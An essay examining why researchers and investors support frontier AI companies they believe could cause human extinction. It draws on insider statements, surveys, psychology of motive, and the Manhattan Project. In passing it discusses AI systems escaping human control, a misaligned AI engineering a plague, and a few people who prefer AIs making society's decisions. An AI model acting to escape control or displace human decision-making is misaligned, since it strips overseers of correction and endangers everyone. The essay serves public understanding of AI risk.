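# Why people work for or invest in AI companies they consider dangerous

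## Who supports AI companies they believe to be dangerous

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the people who build, finance or oversee these companies believe that AI poses a catastrophic risk, meaning that it could kill most of humanity or permanently take control away from humans. Some of them stay at their company while saying openly that the systems it is working towards carry this risk.

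Supporting a company can mean working for it, investing in it, funding it through grants or donations, advising it or sitting on its board. People who support a company they consider dangerous have given many reasons, and their critics have proposed others. Supporters may expect benefits large enough to justify the risk. They may think someone else would build the same thing anyway. They may hope to change the company from inside, to see models and information that outsiders cannot, or to be well placed to act later. They may want the money, or like the status, the colleagues and the work.

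The two main fears are that people will use AI to do enormous harm and that an AI system will escape human control and do the harm itself. Many insiders worry that alignment, the work of building AI systems whose goals match what people want, will not be finished in time. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke ranks an engineered plague as the most plausible way for a misaligned AI to end humanity, ahead of a nuclear war that it starts.

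### What insiders said in September 2026

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the frontier companies of gambling with people's lives, two colleagues who stayed at the company publicly backed him (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to get one. He was talking about future systems, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low".

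Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, and nobody has published a count to support it. If he is right, ignorance is a poor explanation of why people stay, because the staff who know most about the systems and have the most say over them would also be the most worried. Anthropic's history may contribute to the pattern. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so its longest-serving staff include people who came because they were already worried about AI.

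Insiders elsewhere gave similar or higher figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without specifying a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

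These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Hubinger's covers ten years, Williams's covers three and applies only if governments and companies do nothing, and Amodei's includes disasters short of extinction. They are also rough personal judgements, not based on a model or a track record. Still, people with senior jobs at three companies put the danger at around one in ten or higher and went on doing those jobs.

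Some insiders warned of danger without giving a number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was also one of more than 1,000 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow automated AI development. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined OpenAI in September 2026 while citing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control.

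Employees of AI companies do not all fear the technology equally. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well (quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*). Working at a successful technology company needs no special explanation when an employee does not believe in the danger.

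### Surveys of AI researchers

A few outspoken people may not represent the wider field. In the newest poll, which *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could favour that policy without expecting extinction.

The main source for probability estimates is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In answer to one version of a question about extinction risk, 1,321 of them gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human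 species" (figures from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. On a related question, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Hubinger's estimate is therefore higher than the typical researcher's but well within the range of the field.

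The 2022 round of the same survey is now mainly of historical interest, though journalists still cite it. AI Impacts received responses from 738 people before ChatGPT was released. The median estimate was 5%, or 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different picture. It analyses 4,260 survey responses from June and July 2024. Asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. Overall, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, and they see their own result as a corrective to the attention that extinction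 gets.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. The open question measures people's greatest worry, whereas AI Impacts measured how likely people think one particular outcome is. The 3% figure shows that extinction is the main worry of few researchers, but the other 97% may still think it possible.

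Who chose to reply could also have affected the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, that respondents were paid, and that the invitation did not mention risk. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed amount to about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the topic did not produce the headline figure. Self-selection can have a large effect when nobody guards against it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member answered 40–60% to a question nearly identical to the 2023 one.

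A June 2026 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The panel had 272 international experts, according to MIT Sloan. Even assuming that governments and companies adopt practical safeguards over the next five years, the panel gave 5 of 24 risk categories a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The harms they considered included financial disaster and authoritarian takeover as well as extinction. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said people would treat risks of that size as intolerable in nuclear power or aviation.

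None of this research sampled the staff of frontier companies as a group. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The surveys show that serious fear of catastrophe is common among people who have no frontier company to promote. The only evidence of how common it is inside OpenAI or Anthropic is testimony.

### Whether the fear is marketing

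Many readers of the September statements did not believe them. Goedecke lists the explanations that circulated: the statements were a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to raise share prices. If one of these is right, the people who talk about extinction do not believe in it, so there is no contradiction to explain.

The suspicion has a reasonable basis. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that can attract investors. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own. Nolan writes that both companies wanted to "score marketing points" as they got ready. A reputation for worrying about danger also helps with recruitment. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because Anthropic seemed to take safety more seriously. Regulation can also help large companies,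 which can afford compliance costs that would put a small rival out of business. Critics of the AI Impacts survey have argued, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which would help the companies responsible.

A motive to say something is weak evidence that the speaker does not believe it. But if the fear that AI executives express were marketing, one would expect it to appear when there was something to sell. One would also expect the executives with the most to gain to voice it most loudly, and to sound calmer in private than in public.

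Warnings about dangerous AI began before anyone had a chatbot to sell, so they did not start as marketing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than itself, and called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to be kept under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces the modern worry back to that passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential early writer on the danger, was publishing papers on it by 2008, as Goedecke points out. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts about the risks of superintelligence, and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

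In December 2024, a freelance journalist reviewed the public remarks of the people who run the largest technology companies for The Obsolete Newsletter and found that Elon Musk was the only current leader who had said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which had gained perhaps more than any other company from the boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook arranged a meeting with Musk to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to make safety rules binding, which weakens the claim that AI companies talk up the danger to encourage regulation.

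An employee of a leading AI company, who said they had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant", told the same journalist that the concern was usually genuine. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express more fear among themselves. The employee is anonymous and has an interest in the matter. Coxon's account deserves more weight, since he was attacking the companies at the time and had no reason to make them look sincere.

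Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the hardest case to judge. In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI's formal founding, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. A reader of the newsletter cynically suggested that Altman had talked up the danger while it brought in money and support, then dropped it once caution became a disadvantage. The journalist largely accepted that this may have happened, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he said in 2015. Altman's record fits either reading, and it also fits the possibility that he changed his mind.

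Hubinger's and Marks's statements fit the marketing theory poorly. A company about to sell shares does not help itself by having its head of alignment science announce that the company has no plan for the central safety problem. Marketing may well influence which executives speak, when, and how strongly, but it does not explain what dozens of researchers say they believe, often to their employer's embarrassment.

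### Four beliefs that people run together

A person can fear AI, then, and mean it, and work at a frontier company. Whether that is strange depends on what exactly the person believes. "She thinks it's dangerous and she works there anyway" could describe someone who holds any of these:

1. AI is dangerous.
2. This company adds to the danger.
3. My support adds to the danger.
4. My support adds more danger than it removes.

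Suppose an engineer called Ruth wants to lower catastrophic risk, tests a frontier company's models for dangerous abilities, and thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. That belief alone gives her no reason to leave, and it may be why she applied. Alex Turner, who worked at Google DeepMind until June 2026, said of the possibility that AI could kill everyone that "it was literally my day job to think about how to stop that".

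Suppose Ruth also comes to think that her employer is net-harmful, meaning that its existence raises catastrophic risk more than its good actions lower that risk. She might wish that nobody had founded the company, but resigning would not undo its founding. The difference her support makes is what matters to her decision, and she can find it only by comparing the world in which she works there with the counterfactual in which she doesn't.

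Ruth may then notice that her own work does some harm. Her tests reassure customers, and the revenue they bring in lets the company build larger models sooner. Suppose she estimates that this raises the chance of catastrophe by two in a million, but that her tests also lower it by three in a million by catching faults nobody else would have caught. On those estimates, her presence reduces the risk by one in a million overall. (The figures are invented, and a real person in her position could not measure the effects so precisely.) By her own reasoning she should stay, even though she thinks that AI is dangerous, that the company makes things worse and that her own work contributes to the danger.

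Her behaviour conflicts with her aim only if the two figures are swapped, so that her work adds three in a million to the risk and removes two. She would then lower the risk by leaving, and she would know it. She could be in this position without believing that the company is harmful on balance. Someone could admire a company's safety research and still believe that his own job, selling its models faster, does more harm than good.

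In his published remarks, Hubinger discusses the danger of AI and the lack of a plan. Marks also discusses why companies keep building it. Neither man, in the remarks Nolan quotes, says that his own work makes catastrophe more likely on balance, which is unsurprising because people rarely say that about a job they intend to keep.

Ruth's case also depends on what she wants. An engineer who agreed that his work raised the risk, but cared more about his salary or about curing a disease, would not be acting inconsistently, though others might find him reckless. Someone who does want to lower the risk has an incentive to misjudge her own effect on it. If Ruth likes her job, she will find it easy to count every fault she catches and overlook the revenue. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. She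 could then explain honestly why she stays and still be mistaken about her reasons.

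## What evidence would tell one motive from another

Suppose someone asks Ruth, the engineer who tests a frontier company's models, why she stays, and she answers that she catches faults nobody else would. If that is true, it is a justifying reason, meaning a fact that makes staying sensible whether or not she ever thinks about it. It is also her stated reason, because it is the answer she gives. Her motive is whatever led her to stay, which could be something else, such as her salary, even if her tests do lower the risk.

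These are easy to confuse. A defender of Ruth who shows that her argument is sound has not shown that it motivated her, and a critic who finds out what she earns has not shown that the argument is bad.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They say AI researchers now often defend their work by arguing that China would otherwise get there first, but "that isn't what they said when OpenAI began". The argument about China could be sound, and it could be why someone took a job in 2025, but it can't explain why OpenAI's founders started the company unless they already had it in mind.

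### Why people's own explanations are weak evidence

Some people lie about their motives. Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of AI researchers in San Francisco, told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care because the best researchers care about it. People also adjust what they say to suit their listeners, and in much of Silicon Valley "doomer" is an insult.

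Honest people can also be wrong about their own motives. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. The paper's opening examples of questions that people answer readily include "Why did you take that job?"

In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review, psychologists gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They gave some volunteers a good reason for the second round, that the research was very important, and others a poor one, that the experimenter was curious. The volunteers given the poor reason learned faster the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks. The psychologists thought these volunteers had justified the second round to themselves by deciding that the shocks were not so bad. Yet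 when asked, they did not report significantly less pain than the others.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people report their motives by applying a general theory of what usually causes such behaviour, not by looking inward. Their reports are right when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. A salary is both, so an employee who works for the money can know that she does. But the hope of making a company safer is also a plausible reason to take a job there, so she could sincerely give that reason even if it had made no difference to her decision.

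Other psychologists disputed the extent of this. A reanalysis of one of the experiments found clear evidence that subjects were aware of what had influenced them. The experiments also studied brief episodes in a laboratory, whereas someone with a job offer may think about it for weeks and discuss it with friends. So what people say about their careers should count as evidence, but not be taken at face value.

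*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) explains how wanting a conclusion affects how people reason about it. Someone who only wants to be accurate uses the methods that seem most likely to be right, while someone who wants a particular answer searches her memory for material that fits and tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall more of her successes than her failures. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted the opposite answer.

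Kunda also stresses that people can't believe whatever they like. They need a justification that seems reasonable, and strong evidence often forces them to accept conclusions they dislike. This limit is weak at a frontier company because nobody can measure whether Ruth's tests lower catastrophic risk by three in a million or not at all, so a capable person can build a respectable case either way. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent motivated reasoning. Kahan's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* describes research in which expert scientists favoured evidence for the conclusions they hoped to reach.

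Kunda reviews findings that people judge more carefully when they expect to defend their judgement to others, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. An engineer who argued her case to a sceptical friend before accepting a job has therefore given better evidence of her reasons than one who works out a defence after a journalist asks for one.

### Five tests

Behaviour is useful evidence when different motives would lead to different behaviour. The five tests below each look for a situation of that kind.

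The simplest test is to see what happens when the condition behind a reason disappears. Someone who works on advanced AI only because a rival would otherwise build it first can be expected to stop if the rival gives up. But such conditions seldom end at a clear point, and by the time one does, that person may have found another reason to continue.

It also helps to see how people respond when the trade-off between pay and influence changes. A person who wants influence should accept less money in exchange for more say, while a person who wants money should go where the pay is better. Such choices are costly signals, meaning that they are better evidence of a motive than words are because the person gives something up. They are weaker evidence when the sacrifice is small, as when a researcher who has already sold ten million dollars' worth of shares takes a pay cut.

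Another test is whether supporters leave when they can get what they say they want without supporting the company. If Ruth says she stays because she needs to study the newest models, she should be willing to move to a public institute that offers her the same models. If she refuses, she may have another reason for staying. But the offer has to be equivalent, which it isn't if the institute gets the models three months late or can't publish what it finds.

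If Ruth took the job because she believed the company did more good than harm, she must have believed it before she accepted. A belief she formed later can't have caused her to join, although it may be why she stays, and she may have formed it because of something she learned there. Her memory is a poor guide to when she formed the belief, so dated letters and posts are better evidence. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the view they had argued for, then reported that they had also held it a week earlier.

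Finally, some supporters name an exit condition, an event that would make them leave the company or sell their stake. In *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, Lizka suggests doing this for any long project that raises ethical doubts, and offers a template with two lists: events that would definitely make the person leave, and events that would make her seriously consider it. Lizka also recommends showing the notes to somebody trustworthy. An exit condition is informative only once the event has happened. If the person then leaves, that is good evidence that her stated reason was the real one. If she stays, she may have been fooling herself or may have changed her mind for a good reason, so her explanation deserves close reading.

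The table gives the behaviour to expect from someone with only one motive.

| Motive | The condition ends | The price changes | The same good is available elsewhere | When the belief began | Exit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | Leaves if the benefits come to look unlikely, or small next to the risk | Accepts lower pay | Moves to a safer project that would bring the same benefits | Had high hopes for AI before joining | Names a level of risk that would be too high, and leaves if it is reached |
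| Someone else would build it | Leaves if the rivals stop | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Thought AI was inevitable before joining | Promises to stop if the others do, and stops |
| Influence | Leaves if the company stops listening | Gives up pay for more say | Moves to a regulator with as much power over the company | Expected to change the company before joining | Names a decision that would show the effort had failed, and leaves after it |
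| Access | Leaves if the company closes off its models or information | Gives up pay for better access | Works outside once outsiders can see the same things | Had a use for the access before joining | Leaves when the access no longer serves that use |
| Option value (being able to act later) | Leaves once there is nothing more to wait for | Gives up pay to remain free to leave | Moves to an outside job that keeps the same choices open | Joined with a plan to decide later | Names a date or event for deciding, and decides |
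| Money | Leaves when the shares lose their value, or after selling them | Follows the higher offer | Moves to a harmless company that pays as well | Became reassured about the risk after the offer arrived | Names none, or stays when the event happens |
| Status and the appeal of the work | Leaves when the job becomes dull or loses prestige | Gives up pay for admired colleagues or better problems | Moves to equally admired and interesting work | Became reassured about the risk after joining | Names none, or stays when the event happens |

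Two cells have no prediction for the belief that someone else would build it. That belief removes an objection to taking the job but gives no reason to want it, so some other motive must attract a person who holds it. The predictions for money and status look alike in the last two columns, and price is the best way to tell these motives apart.

### How far one observation should move a judgement

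People have mixed motives and act inconsistently, so a single test can seldom establish why someone acted. It can still make one motive more or less likely, and simple arithmetic shows roughly by how much.

Imagine a researcher who is at a frontier company either for influence or for pay, and suppose that the two are equally likely. She then turns down a better-paid job in order to take a safety post. Suppose also that 60% of people who want influence would do this, against 20% of people who want pay. (Nobody has measured these percentages.) The rule for updating is to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

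new odds = old odds × (60% ÷ 20%) = 1 × 3 = 3

If a researcher takes the safety post, the probability that they want influence rises from 50% to 75%, or from even odds to 3 to 1. Out of 100 researchers who want influence and 100 who want pay, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would take the post, so 60 of the 80 who take it want influence.

Asking her would tell us less. If 90% of the people who want influence would say so, and 75% of the people who want pay would also say they were there for influence, the ratio is only 1.2. Her saying it would raise the probability that she wants influence from 50% to about 55%. This is weak evidence because a researcher motivated by pay would probably say the same.

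Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose the company later does something she had said would make her leave, and she stays. If a person who wants pay is twice as likely to stay at that point as a person with the other motive, odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the other motive fall to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. This works only if each observation adds information that the earlier ones did not, so five interviews in which she gives the same answer don't count as five pieces of evidence.

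The 3 to 1 figure also compares only influence and pay. A researcher who wanted the respect of safety-minded colleagues might take the same post just as readily, so her choice would not show whether she wanted influence or status.

### When the German bomb disappeared

Joseph Rotblat is a historical example of someone whose reason for joining a weapons project stopped applying while the project continued. A Polish physicist, he moved to Liverpool in 1939, having already realised that a nuclear bomb might be possible and disliked the idea. After Germany overran Poland, he decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. At the beginning of 1944 he went to Los Alamos to work on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. That March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue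 the Soviets. Towards the end of the year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Almost everyone else stayed, including many scientists who had come mainly because they feared a German bomb. *Rotblat Account*, a museum's excerpt from an essay Rotblat published in 1985, gives their reasons. His colleagues most often said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right, and felt that debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed that the work should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. According to Rotblat, all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience. The majority, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and left it to others to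 decide how to use their work.

These scientists stayed at Los Alamos after they no longer feared Germany, so by the end something else was enough to keep them there. The case is good evidence that interesting work and career worries can keep people in a job after their original reason for taking it has gone, even when the job is building a weapon of mass destruction.

It is weaker evidence about any particular scientist, partly because Rotblat's colleagues may not have known what he knew. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1989), he recalled that James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him in October 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat said that others did not have this information. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised by the date, because the Allied mission investigating the German programme had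 not yet found its evidence. A physicist who stayed through that winter might still have been afraid of Hitler. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed any doubt, but the bomb test did not take place until July, so the strongest evidence about motive comes from the scientists who kept working through those last months.

According to a writer for The New York Review of Books who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat in 2005, security officials threatened to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not ask them about their own reasons at the time. His list comes from conversations before he gave notice and others long afterwards, and he gives no numbers. These are also stated reasons, with all the weaknesses of that kind of evidence, and they are reported second-hand.

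The argument about Japan is especially hard to interpret. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said that many scientists changed their view of the bomb as they learned how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners. The war in the Pacific went on after Germany surrendered, so the argument may have persuaded people. It would also have suited a scientist who badly wanted to finish the bomb and needed a respectable reason. An observer who knew only that a scientist stayed could not tell which motive he had.

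Rotblat's case is less clear-cut than the usual story suggests. He told the National Security Archive's interviewer that he had doubted his reason for being at Los Alamos as soon as he saw how much effort the bomb required. He stayed for most of a year anyway, because the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he left, the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he admitted in 1989 that this was partly true. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in his archive are inconsistent with parts of his account. But the test depends mainly on the undisputed fact that he left and nearly everyone else stayed.

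To explain why Rotblat was different, Lizka points out that he had worked through the arguments for and against a bomb by himself before anybody recruited him. He was also less absorbed in the social life of Los Alamos, where many of the scientists were young, admired their leaders and had a strong sense of shared mission. His reason for joining was specific enough that he could recognise when it no longer applied. His example supports writing down an exit condition before starting, although it is only one case.

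### What AI researchers say off the record

Sun asked AI researchers at frontier companies directly about their motives, in off-the-record interviews of about an hour each that covered their broad views on AI. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost everyone said they had no idea. Most expected AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years, and some also thought there was about a 10% chance that it would kill everybody. Sun then asked why they were building it and whether that felt dissonant.

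According to Jasmine Sun, the most common reason people gave was that the benefits, such as an end to disease, cheap goods and perhaps lives of leisure, would be worth the risk. Many researchers also believed that somebody would inevitably build superintelligence, so if one company withdrew, its rivals would simply carry on. They often added that they could at least help make the technology safer, and they also cited money. Some wanted a financial stake in the future because they feared that people without one would become a "permanent underclass". The summary published with the podcast, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), lists the same motives.

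Sun also met a few people who did not mind, or even preferred, a future in which AIs make most of society's decisions. One told her he worried that the "monkeys," meaning humans, would still be running things. She heard these remarks in casual conversation with prominent people in the AI world, and she does not think the view is common inside the companies.

These off-the-record conversations are better evidence than press interviews because people have less reason to repeat the company's line, and the researchers who admitted to wanting money had little to gain by saying so. But people can still deceive themselves off the record. When Sun asks people whether their work feels dissonant, they will naturally try to show that it doesn't, and the reasons they give may have had nothing to do with why they took the job.

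Readers also can't check the results. Sun did not choose her subjects at random, and in the podcast she does not say how many there were, which companies they worked for or how many gave each answer. She summarizes their replies from many conversations rather than quoting anyone. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she mentions more than 50 interviews, but that is not the sample size for her findings about motives. Those interviews were for a New York Times essay about AI and jobs, and they included economists and policy experts. Her conversations are good evidence that people at frontier companies give each of these reasons, but only a rough guide to how common each one is.

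### The people who are missing

Sun spoke to people who had taken the job and stayed. Any study of an AI company's staff has the same selection problem, because the people most troubled by the work may never join or may leave soon after.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* names Max Born and Lise Meitner among those who refused to join it. Someone who studied only the scientists at Los Alamos in 1945 would have concluded that physicists had few objections to building the bomb, because several of those with the strongest objections had left or never joined. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about AI. Some people in 2015 already worried that superintelligence would be very hard to align, but they write that "none of them founded OpenAI."

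Interviewing only current employees can greatly understate how much people's beliefs affect where they work. Suppose that 100 researchers believe a company does more harm than good, and all of them get an offer. Eighty refuse, and ten of the 20 who accept resign within a year. A visitor who meets the remaining ten may conclude that such beliefs don't affect behaviour, even though they led 90 of the 100 to refuse or resign. Real departures can distort a poll in the same way. One taken at frontier companies in October 2026 would have missed Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner, who had both left by then.

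Selection also affects which reasons are common among employees. If most people who accept offers think they can change the company, then most of the staff will believe they have influence, whether or not they do. That belief may really have been their motive for joining, but its popularity among them is not evidence that it is true.

### People with several sufficient motives

Sun described researchers who thought AI was inevitable, hoped to make it safer and wanted a share of the proceeds. Either of the last two motives might have been enough. Philosophers call an act overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have produced it alone.

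Testing motives one at a time is misleading when a person has several and any one of them would be enough. Suppose Ruth would stay at her company for the influence alone, the salary alone or her colleagues alone. If the company halved her salary, she would stay, which would suggest that she isn't there for the money. She would also stay if she lost only her influence or only her colleagues. Each motive would look irrelevant when tested separately, yet she would leave if all three disappeared.

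When no motive is enough alone, an observer can mistake one motive for the whole explanation. If Ruth needs both the influence and the salary to put up with the job, she will leave when she loses either one. Somebody who saw her resign after a pay cut would conclude that she had been there for the money, while somebody who saw her resign after losing an argument about safety would conclude that she had acted on principle.

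Yudkowsky and Soares list many reasons why people might build something that could kill them, including money, prestige, misplaced optimism and a failure to feel what the word "extinction" means. They add that not all of these reasons seem necessary. Profitable and reckless behaviour is common in history, and two or three of the reasons would account for it. A person might therefore have behaved the same way without a given motive on the list, even one they confess to.

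Researchers can distinguish between motives by looking for people who have one without the others. A board member who receives no pay and owns no shares can influence the company's decisions without having a financial interest in them. Former employees who kept their shares still benefit if the company does well, but they no longer have a say in what it does. A safety researcher who could earn as much at a university has less reason than most to stay for the money. If unpaid board members without shares defend a company's decisions as firmly as its shareholders do, money is not needed to explain the defence.

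## Accepting the risk for the expected benefits

The most common reason researchers gave Sun for building AI was probably that the benefits would be worth the risk. She told 80,000 Hours that they hope people will become immortal, nobody will have to pay for a house or a car, and those whose jobs disappear will live on a universal basic income. She thinks this vision really does inspire many of them.

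Their reasoning can be set out as an argument:

1. If advanced AI goes well, it will end most disease and poverty.
2. That would be good enough to outweigh a serious chance that it kills everyone.
3. Waiting would not offer a better gamble.
4. So it is worth building AI now, and worth helping to build it.

Sun reports that researchers compared a future with AI to a future without it, but she does not mention the option of waiting. The conclusion that the risk is worth taking depends on waiting being no better. A 10% risk of death may be worth taking for a cure for ageing, but not if the same cure will be available in three years at a 5% risk.

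### A selfish calculation

Suppose that Ruth can expect to live another 40 years and cares only about how long she lives. AI has a 10% chance of killing her as soon as somebody builds it. If it goes well, it adds some number of years, x, to her life. She breaks even, compared with a world in which nobody ever builds it, when

90% × (40 + x) = 40

which gives x ≈ 4.4. If she expects AI to add more than 4.4 years to her life, she should prefer the gamble to never having AI at all.

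Now compare building it today with building it in three years. Suppose that Ruth's chance of dying from ordinary causes is 0.2% a year, a plausible figure for a healthy 40-year-old in a rich country. Over three years that comes to about 0.6%. If companies build AI today, she has a 90% chance of surviving to enjoy it. If they wait, she has a 99.4% chance of living through the delay, and then she faces whatever risk remains. The two options are equal if that risk is about 9.5%:

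99.4% × 90.5% ≈ 90%

So Ruth is better off waiting if three years of safety research lowers the risk by more than about half a percentage point. If the research halves the risk to 5%, her chance of surviving to enjoy AI rises from 90% to 94.4%.

The answer is different for someone who is seriously ill. A person with a 10% chance of dying each year has a 27% chance of dying within three years. Even if the delay removed all the danger from AI, it would reduce her chance of living to benefit from 90% to 73%. If success would give her decades of healthy life, she should want companies to hurry. Many people in their late eighties have a similar yearly risk of dying.

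### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a model in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. (He says that he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.) Society should keep using the AI until

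v = g ÷ δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is around $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g ÷ δ is 10. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. Once it reaches 10, the gamble is no longer worthwhile.

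How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If money can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, the best plan in Jones's main example is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

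Jones also considers a risk that society takes only once, at the start. If wellbeing has a ceiling, he finds that 10% growth justifies a risk of only about 2–5%, and even infinite wealth justifies only about 3–7%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 26–29%. On these figures, the hope of curing disease could justify a 10% risk of extinction, while the hope of getting rich could not, because extra years of life do not lose value in his model as extra money does.

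These cut-offs come from comparing AI with no AI. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, but leaves that option out of his models. Houlden (2024) added the option in an extension of *‘The AI Dilemma’*, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is best in some cases.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about the dangers of AI. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. The paper counts only the interests of people alive now.

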